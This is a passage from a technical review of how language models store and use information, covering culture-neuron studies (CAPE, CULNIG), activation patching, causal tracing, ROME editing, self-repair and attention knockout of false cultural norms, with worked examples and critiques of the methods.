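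Suppose a stream has one axis each for Finland, mythology, tax law and the name Ukko. A neuron has the key $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, a bias of −5 and the value $(0, 0, 0, 2)$. For a text about Finnish mythology, with the state $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, its activation is $3 + 4 - 5 = 2$, so it writes $(0, 0, 0, 4)$. For a text about Finnish tax law, with the state $(3, 0, 4, 0)$, the result is −2, which $f$ sets to zero, so the neuron writes nothing. The neuron's weights store the association between Finnish mythology and Ukko, but only in one direction, so going from Ukko to Finland would take another neuron. This may be one reason models in the mythology study recognised names much better than they recalled them.

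Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, and graduate students read the 25 text openings that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to openings that ended in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to openings about television shows. The most common pattern was a shared last word in the lower layers and a shared topic from layer 10 upwards.

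They also applied the unembedding to the values. In the lower layers, the top token almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's best example. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random tokens. Neurons near the output are therefore more likely to write something close to a word.

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two keys:

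$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The gate, $g_i \cdot x$, determines whether the neuron is active, but the other factor sets the size and sign of what it writes, so a neuron with an open gate can write its value, the opposite of its value, or almost nothing.

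### Why a fact rarely has a neuron of its own

If a neuron can store an association, researchers might locate a fact by finding the neuron that stores it. As Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Dai and colleagues proposed a search for such "knowledge neurons" in 2022. They used gradients to measure what each neuron contributes to an answer, and found a few neurons in BERT's deep layers that supported the recall of a fact.

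Usually, though, many neurons write at once. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical text. They decoded each layer's total output with the unembedding and compared its top token with each neuron's top token. At every layer, no neuron's top token matched the layer's in at least 68% of cases. When there was a match, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

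A fact stored across hundreds of neurons may survive the loss of any one of them. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports "fallback" mechanisms in models' choice of language as researchers progressively switch off language neurons. If removing a neuron has no effect, other neurons may be compensating for it.

Studies of culture therefore select thousands of neurons and report which layers contain most of them. The result depends on the scoring method and the cutoff used to select neurons.

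### CAPE: neurons active on one culture's texts

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) adapts a method for finding language neurons called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. LAPE measures how often each neuron's gate is open on texts in each language. Namazifard and Galke made the same calculation for texts from six cultures and called it CAPE, with "culture" in place of "language".

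Let $q_m$ be the share of tokens from culture $m$ on which a neuron's gate is positive. The method rescales the six shares so that they sum to 1 and computes their entropy:

$$q'_m = \frac{q_m}{\sum_{m'} q_{m'}}, \qquad \mathrm{CAPE} = -\sum_m q'_m \ln q'_m.$$

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active on one culture only, and $\ln 6 = 1.79$ if it is equally active on all six. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Two invented neurons show what this favours:

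| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Chinese texts | 30% | 90% |
| Active on each of the other five | 2% | 50% |
| Difference | 28 points | 40 points |
| Entropy | 0.96 | 1.76 |

Neuron A's rescaled shares are 0.75 for one culture and 0.05 for each of the other five, which gives an entropy of 0.96. Neuron B responds to Chinese texts by a wider margin, but its entropy is close to the maximum because it is also active on texts from the other cultures. CAPE therefore favors neurons that are nearly inactive on all but one culture.

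A neuron that responds to Chinese characters fits that description, because each culture's texts are in its own language. The texts came from MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. To separate culture from language, Namazifard and Galke also ran LAPE on Wikipedia in the same six languages. They then removed the neurons specific to each culture's language from that culture's neurons. On average, 56.7% remained, which they called "pure" culture neurons.

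They did this for Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. Culture neurons clustered in the upper layers, and pure culture neurons were distributed similarly but more sparsely. Llama-2-7b, which was trained mostly on English text, had a second cluster near the bottom.

Namazifard and Galke then set the neurons' activations to zero and measured perplexity on held-out MUREL texts. In Llama-3.1-8b, removing a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts, and the pure neurons alone produced 76.3% of this effect. Removing an equal number of random neurons had almost no effect. However, the random neurons apparently weren't matched to the culture's neurons by layer or by how often they are active. Choosing them from the same upper layers would have made the test stricter.

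The preprint concludes that researchers can manipulate culture neurons independently of language neurons. In the conference version, Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) changed this to "largely independently". The preprint also reports that no pure culture neuron was common to all six cultures. This absence tells us little, because a neuron that is equally active on all six has the highest possible entropy, so the method can't select it.

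### CULNIG: neurons that contribute to an answer

Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons that help a model answer questions correctly. Their method, CULNIG, gives each neuron a score at each token of a question:

$$s = n\, \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n},$$

where $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the right answer. The score estimates how much that probability would fall if $n$ were zero. If $n$ is 2 and each unit raises the probability by 0.1, the score is 0.2. This is an approximation, since the probability needn't change in a straight line. But one pass gives the scores of all neurons, while switching them off one at a time would take over a million runs per question in gemma-3-12b-it, a version of Gemma 3 trained to follow instructions.

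Yamamoto and colleagues took each neuron's highest score at any token in a question, then added up these scores over 12,701 multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport. The questions came from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions. They used another 10,331 questions, about education, family and holidays, as the test.

Two controls removed neurons that help for reasons unrelated to culture. The researchers subtracted each neuron's score on prompts that kept the answer options but omitted the question. They also wrote short reading exercises whose answer is a country named in the passage, and discarded the neurons that scored in the top 1%. From the rest, they selected about 1% of MLP neurons and 0.2% of the units that produce queries, keys and values in attention.

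The table shows the percentage accuracy when these "culture-general" neurons are switched off and when an equal number of random neurons are switched off instead. Gemma is gemma-3-12b-it, with 8,087 neurons off, and Llama is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4,268 off.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Gemma: intact | Culture off | Random off | Llama: intact | Culture off | Random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
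| BLEnD, test topics | 25 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 25 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 50 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

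In Gemma, the damage is mostly cultural. Llama loses almost 25 points on general common sense, so its selected neurons also contribute to abilities unrelated to culture.

In all six models tested, most of the neurons are in the lower and middle MLPs. Gemma-3-12b-it has 48 layers, and seven MLPs between layers 7 and 14 contain 3,880 of its 8,087 culture-general neurons (48%).

When Yamamoto and colleagues scored neurons on NormAd instead of BLEnD, they got a mostly different list. Only 1,347 of its 7,989 neurons, about a sixth, were also on the BLEnD list, though that is many more than chance would produce. Yet switching off the BLEnD neurons lowered accuracy on held-out NormAd questions from 55.4% to 50.7%, almost as much as switching off the NormAd neurons did (49.7%). Distributed storage, in which many overlapping sets of neurons contribute to the same answers, would produce this pattern.

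To find neurons for a single country, Yamamoto and colleagues took the neurons with the top 0.3% of scores on its questions, removed the reading-exercise neurons and kept those whose score was at least half a standard deviation above the average over all 16 cultures. In all six models, switching off the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy more on questions about China than on those about any other culture. They conclude that related cultures share neurons. The results for Mexico fit this conclusion, since its neurons affected Spain most after Mexico itself. But China's neurons also affected Spain second most, which doesn't fit. Spain's average rank was 3.7 out of 16, while South Korea's was 10.8.

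### Chinese neurons in one model

Yamamoto and colleagues ran CULNIG and CAPE on gemma-3-12b-it. The 2,667 Chinese neurons CULNIG identified were mainly in the lower and middle MLPs, while the 2,462 pure Chinese neurons CAPE identified were concentrated much closer to the output.

The replication didn't reproduce CAPE's main result. Switching off the language neurons, or the culture neurons before subtraction, raised perplexity most on the matching texts. Switching off the pure culture neurons had little effect. Switching off any of the three sets didn't noticeably change accuracy on BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the MUREL neurons are really language neurons, and language neurons would hardly matter for questions in English.

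How many neurons survived the subtraction varied widely:

| Culture | Neurons found on MUREL | Left after subtraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Pooled over the six cultures, 51% of the neurons survived, not far from the original 56.7%. But two thirds of the surviving neurons are for Chinese culture, and the unweighted average of the six shares is only 37%. A pooled average can therefore make the separation of culture from language look more general than it is.

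It isn't an exact replication, because Namazifard and Galke used the base model, gemma-3-12b-pt, before its training to follow instructions, and settings such as text length may have differed. Yamamoto and colleagues tested CAPE's neurons on questions, but they don't report how switching off CULNIG's neurons affects perplexity on MUREL.

### What could move the neurons up or down

The choice of test explains part of the conflict. Perplexity on Chinese text depends on how well the model predicts every next token, and each of these has to be a Chinese token. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) describes a framework from recent studies in which the final layers turn a shared representation back into the language of the text. Neurons that do this for Chinese would be in the late layers and active mainly on Chinese text, and removing them would raise perplexity. The language-specific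 dictionary features that Wong and colleagues found in the earliest and latest layers fit the same account. In an English multiple-choice test, the model only has to produce a letter, so it does not need these neurons.

Averaging over tokens also affects which neurons are selected. CAPE counts every token of a text equally, though most tokens in a text about a Chinese festival say nothing about China. Yamamoto and colleagues tried something similar within their own method, replacing each neuron's highest score with its average over all tokens. The model, questions and gradients stayed the same, but the selected neurons were now in the lowest and highest MLPs. Switching them off lowered accuracy on BLEnD from 64.2% to only 59.5%, while switching off the original selection lowered it to 37.9%. This is the best evidence on the conflict because only the scoring changed, and it shows that the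 selected neurons can shift to the top of the network without any change of language or genre.

A study of models that answer questions about images suggests that activation frequency is not the whole problem, although a neuron can be active without contributing anything. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) recorded how often neurons were active on questions about 25 cultures, all in English. They compared an entropy method based on LAPE with a margin method, which subtracts a neuron's activity on the runner-up culture from its activity on the top one. In the example above, the margin method would rank neuron B higher because of its 40-point difference, while the entropy method ranks neuron A higher.

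The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 1% of the neurons.

| Model | Entropy: same culture | Entropy: other cultures | Margin: same culture | Margin: other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

With language held constant, the entropy method found almost no neurons specific to a culture. The margin method uses the same frequencies but did find some, at least in two models. Part of the difference may come from a filter that Zhao and colleagues applied before computing entropy. The filter kept only neurons that were very active on at least one culture, and many of those are probably active on every culture.

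The evidence on depth is less clear. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the selected neurons clustered in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, but those selected by the margin method were also spread more evenly over the middle and late layers. The paper places the concentration in "mid-to-late layers" in its introduction but "early to mid" in its summary of results. The depth at which these neurons are found seems to depend on the selection method, even when the texts and the model are the same.

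### Genre and the 1% cutoff

CAPE's subtraction compares different kinds of text, as well as culture with language. The language neurons were identified on Wikipedia, while MUREL contains proverbs, irony, slang, poetry and survey answers rewritten as statements. A neuron that responds to Chinese verse may hardly be active on encyclopedia articles, so it would be counted as a pure Chinese culture neuron. A neuron for a German dialect that rarely appears in German Wikipedia would also be counted as pure culture, though a dialect is as much language as culture. The held-out texts also come from MUREL, so removing a verse or dialect neuron would raise perplexity on them too.

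The cutoff also separates neurons whose ranks hardly differ. A neuron in the lowest 0.9% for culture and the lowest 1.1% for language counts as a pure culture neuron. Suppose the two entropies follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.85 across neurons. About 45% of the neurons in the lowest 1% for culture would also be in the lowest 1% for language. The other 55%, close to the reported 56.7%, would count as pure culture neurons even if both measures mostly reflected language.

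Both problems have fairly simple tests. Researchers could run the same subtraction on two sets of texts that differ in genre but not in culture, such as Chinese encyclopedia articles and Chinese software manuals, and count the neurons that remain. They could also widen the language list from 1% to 2% or 5%. If the culture neurons are separate from language, most of them should still remain.

### Why CULNIG may favour lower layers

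CULNIG's design may also affect the depth at which it finds neurons. Taking each neuron's highest score over all tokens favors lower layers. In the last layer, only the state at the final token can affect the answer, so a neuron there can score at only one token, while a neuron in layer 10 can score at up to 60 tokens in a 60-token question. If scores were pure noise, the highest of 60 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Subtracting the control scores removes part of this advantage, because the control scores are also maxima over tokens.

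The multiple-choice format has a similar effect. An upper-layer neuron that writes the name of a Chinese dish doesn't help a model that has to answer "B". A neuron that helps write "B" gets a similar score with and without the question, so the subtraction tends to eliminate it.

These choices could make CULNIG miss neurons in the upper layers, but they don't explain away the ones it finds. Switching those neurons off also reduced accuracy when models wrote short answers in each culture's own language. In gemma-3-12b-it, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% when the same number of random neurons were switched off. However, the random neurons were apparently not matched by layer. The selected neurons make up about 5% of the MLP in layer 13, roughly seven times their share of the whole model. Switching off as many random neurons in that layer would show how much of the loss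 comes from damaging a heavily used part of the network.

The case that CULNIG's neurons contribute to answers about culture is therefore stronger than the case for CAPE's. It is harder to say whether the upper layers also store cultural knowledge, because neither method is well suited to finding it there. Computing CULNIG's scores on short answers would test this better, since the model would have to write the name of the dish itself.

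## Patching, erasure and knockout: what the output depends on

Researchers can test what an answer depends on by switching off neurons, as in the previous section. They can also change the residual stream itself, or the attention that carries information between its columns, and measure how the output changes. Unlike probes and vocabulary readouts, these experiments can show that a model uses a piece of information. That is different from showing where the model keeps the information, though readers often interpret the results that way.

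### Three ways to change a run

Activation patching needs two prompts, for example one that asks for the supreme sky god of Finnish mythology and one that asks for the Greek equivalent. The researcher runs the model on the Greek prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the Finnish prompt, replacing the state at one layer and one token with the saved state from the same place. The remaining layers compute as usual.

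A common metric is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Suppose "Ukko" leads "Zeus" by 4 in the Finnish run and trails by 2 in the Greek run. If Ukko leads by only 1 after patching, the patch has closed half the gap:

$$\frac{m_{\text{Finnish}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{Finnish}} - m_{\text{Greek}}} = \frac{4 - 1}{4 - (-2)} = 0.5.$$

Erasure replaces a state with something uninformative, such as the average state over other tokens. Zeros would also remove the information, but later layers don't normally receive a state of zeros, so the output could change just because the input is unusual. Using an average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

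Attention knockout cuts a connection between columns without directly editing the states. The researcher sets the raw attention score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity, so the attention weight between them is zero after the softmax. Because the weights must still sum to one, the head draws more on the remaining tokens. A fair test therefore also requires blocking an irrelevant passage of the same length for comparison.

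### Sufficient or necessary

Suppose a model is run once on the right prompt and once on a damaged version of it. Copying a state from the intact run into the damaged one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary.

The tests for sufficiency and necessity can give different results. If two columns both contain "Finnish" and either one is enough to produce the output, each column is sufficient but not necessary. If the output requires "Finnish" from one column and "sky god" from another, both columns are necessary, and neither is sufficient alone.

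| | Restore one column in the damaged run | Damage one column in the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either column is enough | Answer returns | Answer stays right |
| Both columns are needed | Answer stays wrong | Answer is lost |

Whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer also depends on what the damage left intact. If the damage affected only the word "Finnish", restoring one state can bring back "Ukko" because the rest of the question still specifies a sky god.

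### Tracing a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
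3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but one state gets its value from the clean run.

Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer. The total effect is how much the noise lowers it, and the indirect effect is how much one restored state brings back:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. States in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which Meng and colleagues called unsurprising.

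Because the test checks only for sufficiency, a state that merely carries what lower layers wrote will pass it. To find out which sublayers contributed to the effect, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. The middle MLPs therefore seem to turn a representation of the subject into facts about it.

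Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs store the facts and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They tested this by changing the weights with a method called ROME. It treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. Given a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", it changes $W$ so that

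$$\hat{W} k_* = v_*,$$

while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer managed 99.6%, however, so a changed answer on its own is little evidence that the editors had found where the model stores the fact.

### Editing works in the wrong layers too

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For many facts, tracing identified layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits still worked in layers 4–9, the ones that editing methods normally change.

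At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect ROME's failure at that last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most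 when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

Tracing can be defended as a way to find which states carry a fact during a run, while editing tests where changing the weights will alter the answer. Hase and colleagues take this view themselves, and they credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters. They also suggest that an edit can override information from other layers without replacing it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show which layer originally stored the fact.

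In one case that fits the idea of overriding, Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the logit lens first showed a word associated with South Africa at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edit seems to have pushed the stream strongly towards "Germany" rather than replaced the stored fact, because we would expect a replacement to emerge at about the same depth as the old answer.

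The traced layer also varies with the wording. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Three wordings for the Space Needle gave 18, 14 and 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, and all of the layers fall in the same broad region of the network. They support a claim about that region, but a claim about a single layer would need averages over many wordings.

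A newer test further weakens the argument from editing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an earlier finding about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. A probe had identified the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers, and adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful. The same simple method worked much less well at random heads, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in those 16.

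Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. Edits at 16 random heads now often worked as well as those at the 16 chosen heads, and about as well as an edit spread over the heads of every layer. When they trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random, five worked just as well, and none of the five had a high probe score. The original 16 kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

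The structure of the residual stream makes this less surprising. Every head adds to the same sum, so a trained edit at almost any head can write something that later layers respond to. Such an edit shows what those layers respond to, but almost nothing about what the head did before. The experiment covers one broad behaviour in one model, and an edit to a single custom in one country might work in fewer places. Still, any study that successfully edits a "culture layer" should also test the same edit, tuned equally well, at other layers.

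### Patches that create a new pathway

Researchers often want to replace only part of a state, such as its component along a suspected Finland direction. For a direction $d$ of length 1, a state $x$ and a state $y$ from the other prompt, the patched state is

$$x' = x + (d \cdot y - d \cdot x)\, d.$$

This kind of patch can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the information along $d$. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the state $(1, 0)$ for Finnish prompts and $(-1, 0)$ for Greek prompts. Later layers read only the second axis, and the model would answer "Ukko" if the value on that axis were positive.

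Patching along either axis alone has no effect on the output, because no layer reads the first and the two states are equal on the second. Along the diagonal $d = (0.71, 0.71)$, however, the Greek state has a component of −0.71 and the Finnish state one of 0.71, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$ to the Greek state and produces $(0, 1)$, which no ordinary text in this example would produce. The second axis is now positive, so the model answers "Ukko". The patch has used a difference on the first axis, which the model ignores, to change the second, which doesn't normally differ between the two cultures. The result therefore doesn't show that the diagonal normally carries culture to the output, although it can look that way.

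Replacing the whole state avoids this, because it would turn $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. A patch along one direction is therefore suspicious if it has a larger effect than replacing the full state at the same place. The risk is greatest when researchers choose the direction by searching for the largest effect, since that search favours whatever later layers respond to.

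### Later layers can compensate

Removing an important component can also have a misleadingly small effect, because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a head in layer 20 adds 3 to the logit of "Ukko", and a head in layer 24 raises that logit to 3 if it is lower. In a normal run, the second head adds nothing. If a researcher removes the first head, the second adds the missing 3 and the answer doesn't change. A researcher using direct logit attribution would credit the first head with the whole answer, while one who knocked out only that head would conclude that it was unnecessary. Only removing both heads would reveal what they do.

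Normalisation can cause a weaker form of this compensation without any backup head. Suppose a final state is the sum of two writes at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Deleting the first write leaves a length of 4, so after normalisation the second write is a quarter larger than it was before the deletion. This can partly hide the loss if the second write also favours the right answer.

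A component may therefore be active even if knocking it out has no effect. The knockout shows only that the model can produce the same output without that component as long as the rest of the model is intact. The fallback mechanisms reported for language neurons may be another example.

### Why patching the last token carries the answer

Meng and colleagues were unsurprised by the strong effect near the end of the network because it follows from the architecture. A model computes its next-token scores only from the final state at the last token, $T$. Suppose a researcher patches that token with a state $y^{(l)}_T$ from another prompt, the source. In a model with $L$ layers, the final state becomes

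$$\tilde{x}^{(L)}_T = y^{(l)}_T + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \left( \widetilde{\mathrm{Attn}}^{(k)}_T + \widetilde{\mathrm{MLP}}^{(k)}_T \right),$$

where the tildes mark values computed after the patch. The sum can differ from the one in the source run only because attention in the remaining layers still reads the other tokens of the original prompt. The higher the patch, the fewer layers remain in which this can happen. At $l = L$ the sum is empty, and the output is exactly that of the source prompt.

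At the other end, the last token is usually the same in both prompts, for example a colon, so its embeddings are identical and swapping them changes nothing. Any curve of patching effects at the last token must therefore start at the unpatched result and end at the source prompt's result. A pair of prompts about arithmetic or French spelling would produce the same kind of curve.

The experiment can add information about where the curve rises between these two points. The rise shows when the last column has collected enough from the other columns to determine the answer. It doesn't show whether the column then contains the tradition, the finished name, or both, and it gives little evidence about which weights supplied them.

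### Patching between mythologies

Chelombitko and colleagues paired questions that asked for the same role in different traditions and patched states from one question into the other. They measured how often the source tradition's name then got a higher logit than the prompt tradition's name, comparing only the first fragment of each. This rate stayed near its unpatched level in the first third of the network, rose through the middle, and peaked at a median depth of .89. The median peak rate was .75, and the median gain over the unpatched rate was .55. They conclude that culture becomes causally tied to the output late, in the same layers where the right names first appear in the logit lens.

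The architecture predicts most of this. Near the final layer, the patched run has to behave almost like the source run, so the peak rate mainly measures how often the model prefers the correct one of two names when it answers the source question normally. The agreement with the logit lens is also weak support, because both methods test the last column and must approach the model's ordinary output near the final layer.

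The measurements are also sparse. To save computing time, Chelombitko and colleagues patched only every fourth layer. They used five roles with four pairs of cultures, so each rate comes from 20 comparisons. One comparison moves a rate by .05, and a rate of .75 has a standard error of about .10. The smallest model has 16 layers, so its curve has only four points. In a larger study, the highest rate could easily fall one or two patched layers earlier or later.

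The published depths also need correcting, because they seem to be fractions of the highest layer patched rather than of the whole network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its reported depth is .86, but no whole number divided by 32 rounds to .86. Patching every fourth layer of this model reaches layer 28 at most, and 24/28 does round to .86. The figures for 16 of the 17 models with usable patching runs fit this pattern. If this is right, Llama's peak is at .75 of the network's depth, and the median for those 16 models is about .81. Six models peak at a reported depth of 1.00, which would be the last layer tested.

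The eighteenth model, Qwen-3.6-27B, has no usable patching result. The stock opening ("Here") that had spoiled its logit-lens result also spoiled patching, which never raised its rate above the unpatched .45. The .95 in the paper's table is an estimate from the logit lens on a different prompt, so it is not separate causal evidence. Gemma-4-31B's rate peaks at only .40, though it picks the right name in 95% of multiple-choice questions. The first fragments of two names may not reliably indicate what that model would answer.

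The experiment shows that the last column carries information that differs between traditions and affects the model's choice of name. It would be more informative if the two questions differed in both tradition and role. For example, the source question could ask for the Finnish sun god, Päivä, and the other question for the Greek war god, Ares. If the patched model answers "Turisas", the Finnish war god, the patch carried the tradition and the model read the role from the prompt. If it answers "Päivä", the column already held either the finished answer or both the tradition and the role. Running this at every layer would show whether tradition and role reach the last column at different depths. Patching at the word "Finnish" as well would show when the tradition leaves that word's column.

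### Blocking a false norm

Arif and colleagues avoid the problem of the last token by acting on the column where the information starts. To find out where a false norm about a named country takes effect, they stopped every token after the user's message from attending to the norm's tokens. The norm stayed in the prompt, and the model still processed it in the columns of the norm's tokens.

They measured the result in two ways. A quick measure, the margin, is the difference in log-probability between a reference answer that matches the documented norm and one that follows the false norm:

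$$m = \log p(y^{+}) - \log p(y^{-}).$$

For the main results, the model wrote a full answer, and the study's two judge models scored it for resistance. The researchers chose which layers to block using 200 other scenarios, then tested blocking those layers on 400 new ones.

Blocking the norm in every layer raised Llama's share of resisting answers from 18.0% to 58.0% and Gemma's from 14.2% to 66.5%. When the prompt never stated a norm, the shares were 58.8% and 68.0%, so blocking removed almost all of the norm's influence.

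Blocking only a narrow band of layers produced most of this effect. In Llama, blocking layers 12–15 of 32 produced 73% of it, and in Gemma, blocking layers 18–23 of 48 produced 86%. The table shows changes in the share of resisting answers, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm blocked in all layers | +40.0 | +52.2 | – |
| Norm blocked in the middle band | +29.0 | +44.8 | – |
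| Norm blocked in a later band of equal width | +1.5 | +2.2 | – |
| Country blocked in all layers | −1.8 | −4.2 | – |
| Part of the situation blocked in all layers | −4.2 | +0.8 | – |
| Norm erased before the middle band | +43.0 | +54.0 | +29.5 |
| Norm erased after the middle band | +8.2 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

Qwen has no knockout results because most of its layers move information between tokens in a way that researchers can't mask like ordinary attention.

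The band accounts for only about half of the full effect on the margin, 6.3 of 12.5 in Llama and 10.2 of 22.4 in Gemma. This is still enough to decide most answers, because an answer changes as soon as another option becomes more probable. But a good deal of the norm's influence on the probabilities passes through other layers.

The answer position has usually received the norm before the later band, so the small effect of blocking that band doesn't prove that its layers can't read the norm. When the middle band is blocked, later layers may read some of it instead, which could explain part of the 11-point gap in Llama between blocking the middle band and the full block. Blocking both bands together would test this.

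Blocking the country also had little effect. Arif and colleagues infer from this that the country contributes little to resistance once a norm is stated. That inference is less secure, because Llama resisted only 18% of the time to begin with, which left little resistance to lose. Information about the country could also have been copied to other tokens in the user's message before the answer began, and the knockout did not block those tokens.

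### Erasing the norm at different depths

In the erasure experiment, Arif and colleagues removed the norm from its own columns by replacing every state there after a chosen layer with the average state of the text describing the situation. This left in place whatever other columns had already copied. If erasure at some depth no longer changes the answer, the model has already copied the information the answer depends on into other columns.

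In Llama, erasing the norm after layer 8 raised resistance to 61.0%, but erasing it after layer 16 raised resistance only to 26.2%. In Gemma, resistance was 68.2% with erasure after layer 12 and 21.8% with erasure after layer 24. The agreement with the knockouts is good evidence because the two methods interfere with the model in different ways and should have different side effects. The pattern also resembles what Csordás and colleagues found for arithmetic, where erasing a token's state mattered mainly in the first half of the network.

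Erasure also worked on Qwen in a test of 200 scenarios. Erasing the norm after layer 24 of 64 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, and erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance to 54.5%. The second increase is uncertain because one of the two judges found no reliable effect. Measured by the margin, Qwen takes up the norm over a wider range of layers. Erasure still had 86% of its full effect at layer 24, 64% at layer 32 and 10% at layer 56.

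In all three models, the curves for true and false norms nearly coincide. Blocking a true norm in every layer brought Llama and Gemma to almost the same rates as blocking a false one, 58.0% and 67.5%. The models therefore seem to take in a stated norm at the same depth whether or not it is correct.

### Eight heads in one model

The middle band contains 128 attention heads in Llama and 96 in Gemma. Arif and colleagues blocked the norm in each head separately, ranked the heads by the change in the margin, and selected the fewest top-ranked heads that together produced at least half the effect of blocking it in the whole band. They needed eight heads in each model.

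On new scenarios, blocking the norm in Llama's eight selected heads raised resistance to 46.5%, compared with 47.0% for the whole band and 20.5% for eight random heads from the band. Eight of the model's 1,024 heads therefore account for nearly all of the band's effect on the answers. In Gemma, blocking the norm in the selected heads raised resistance only to 23.5%, compared with 59.0% for the whole band. Those heads accounted for 57% of the band's effect on the margin but only 21% of its effect on the written answers, so measuring only the margin would have suggested a small circuit in both models.

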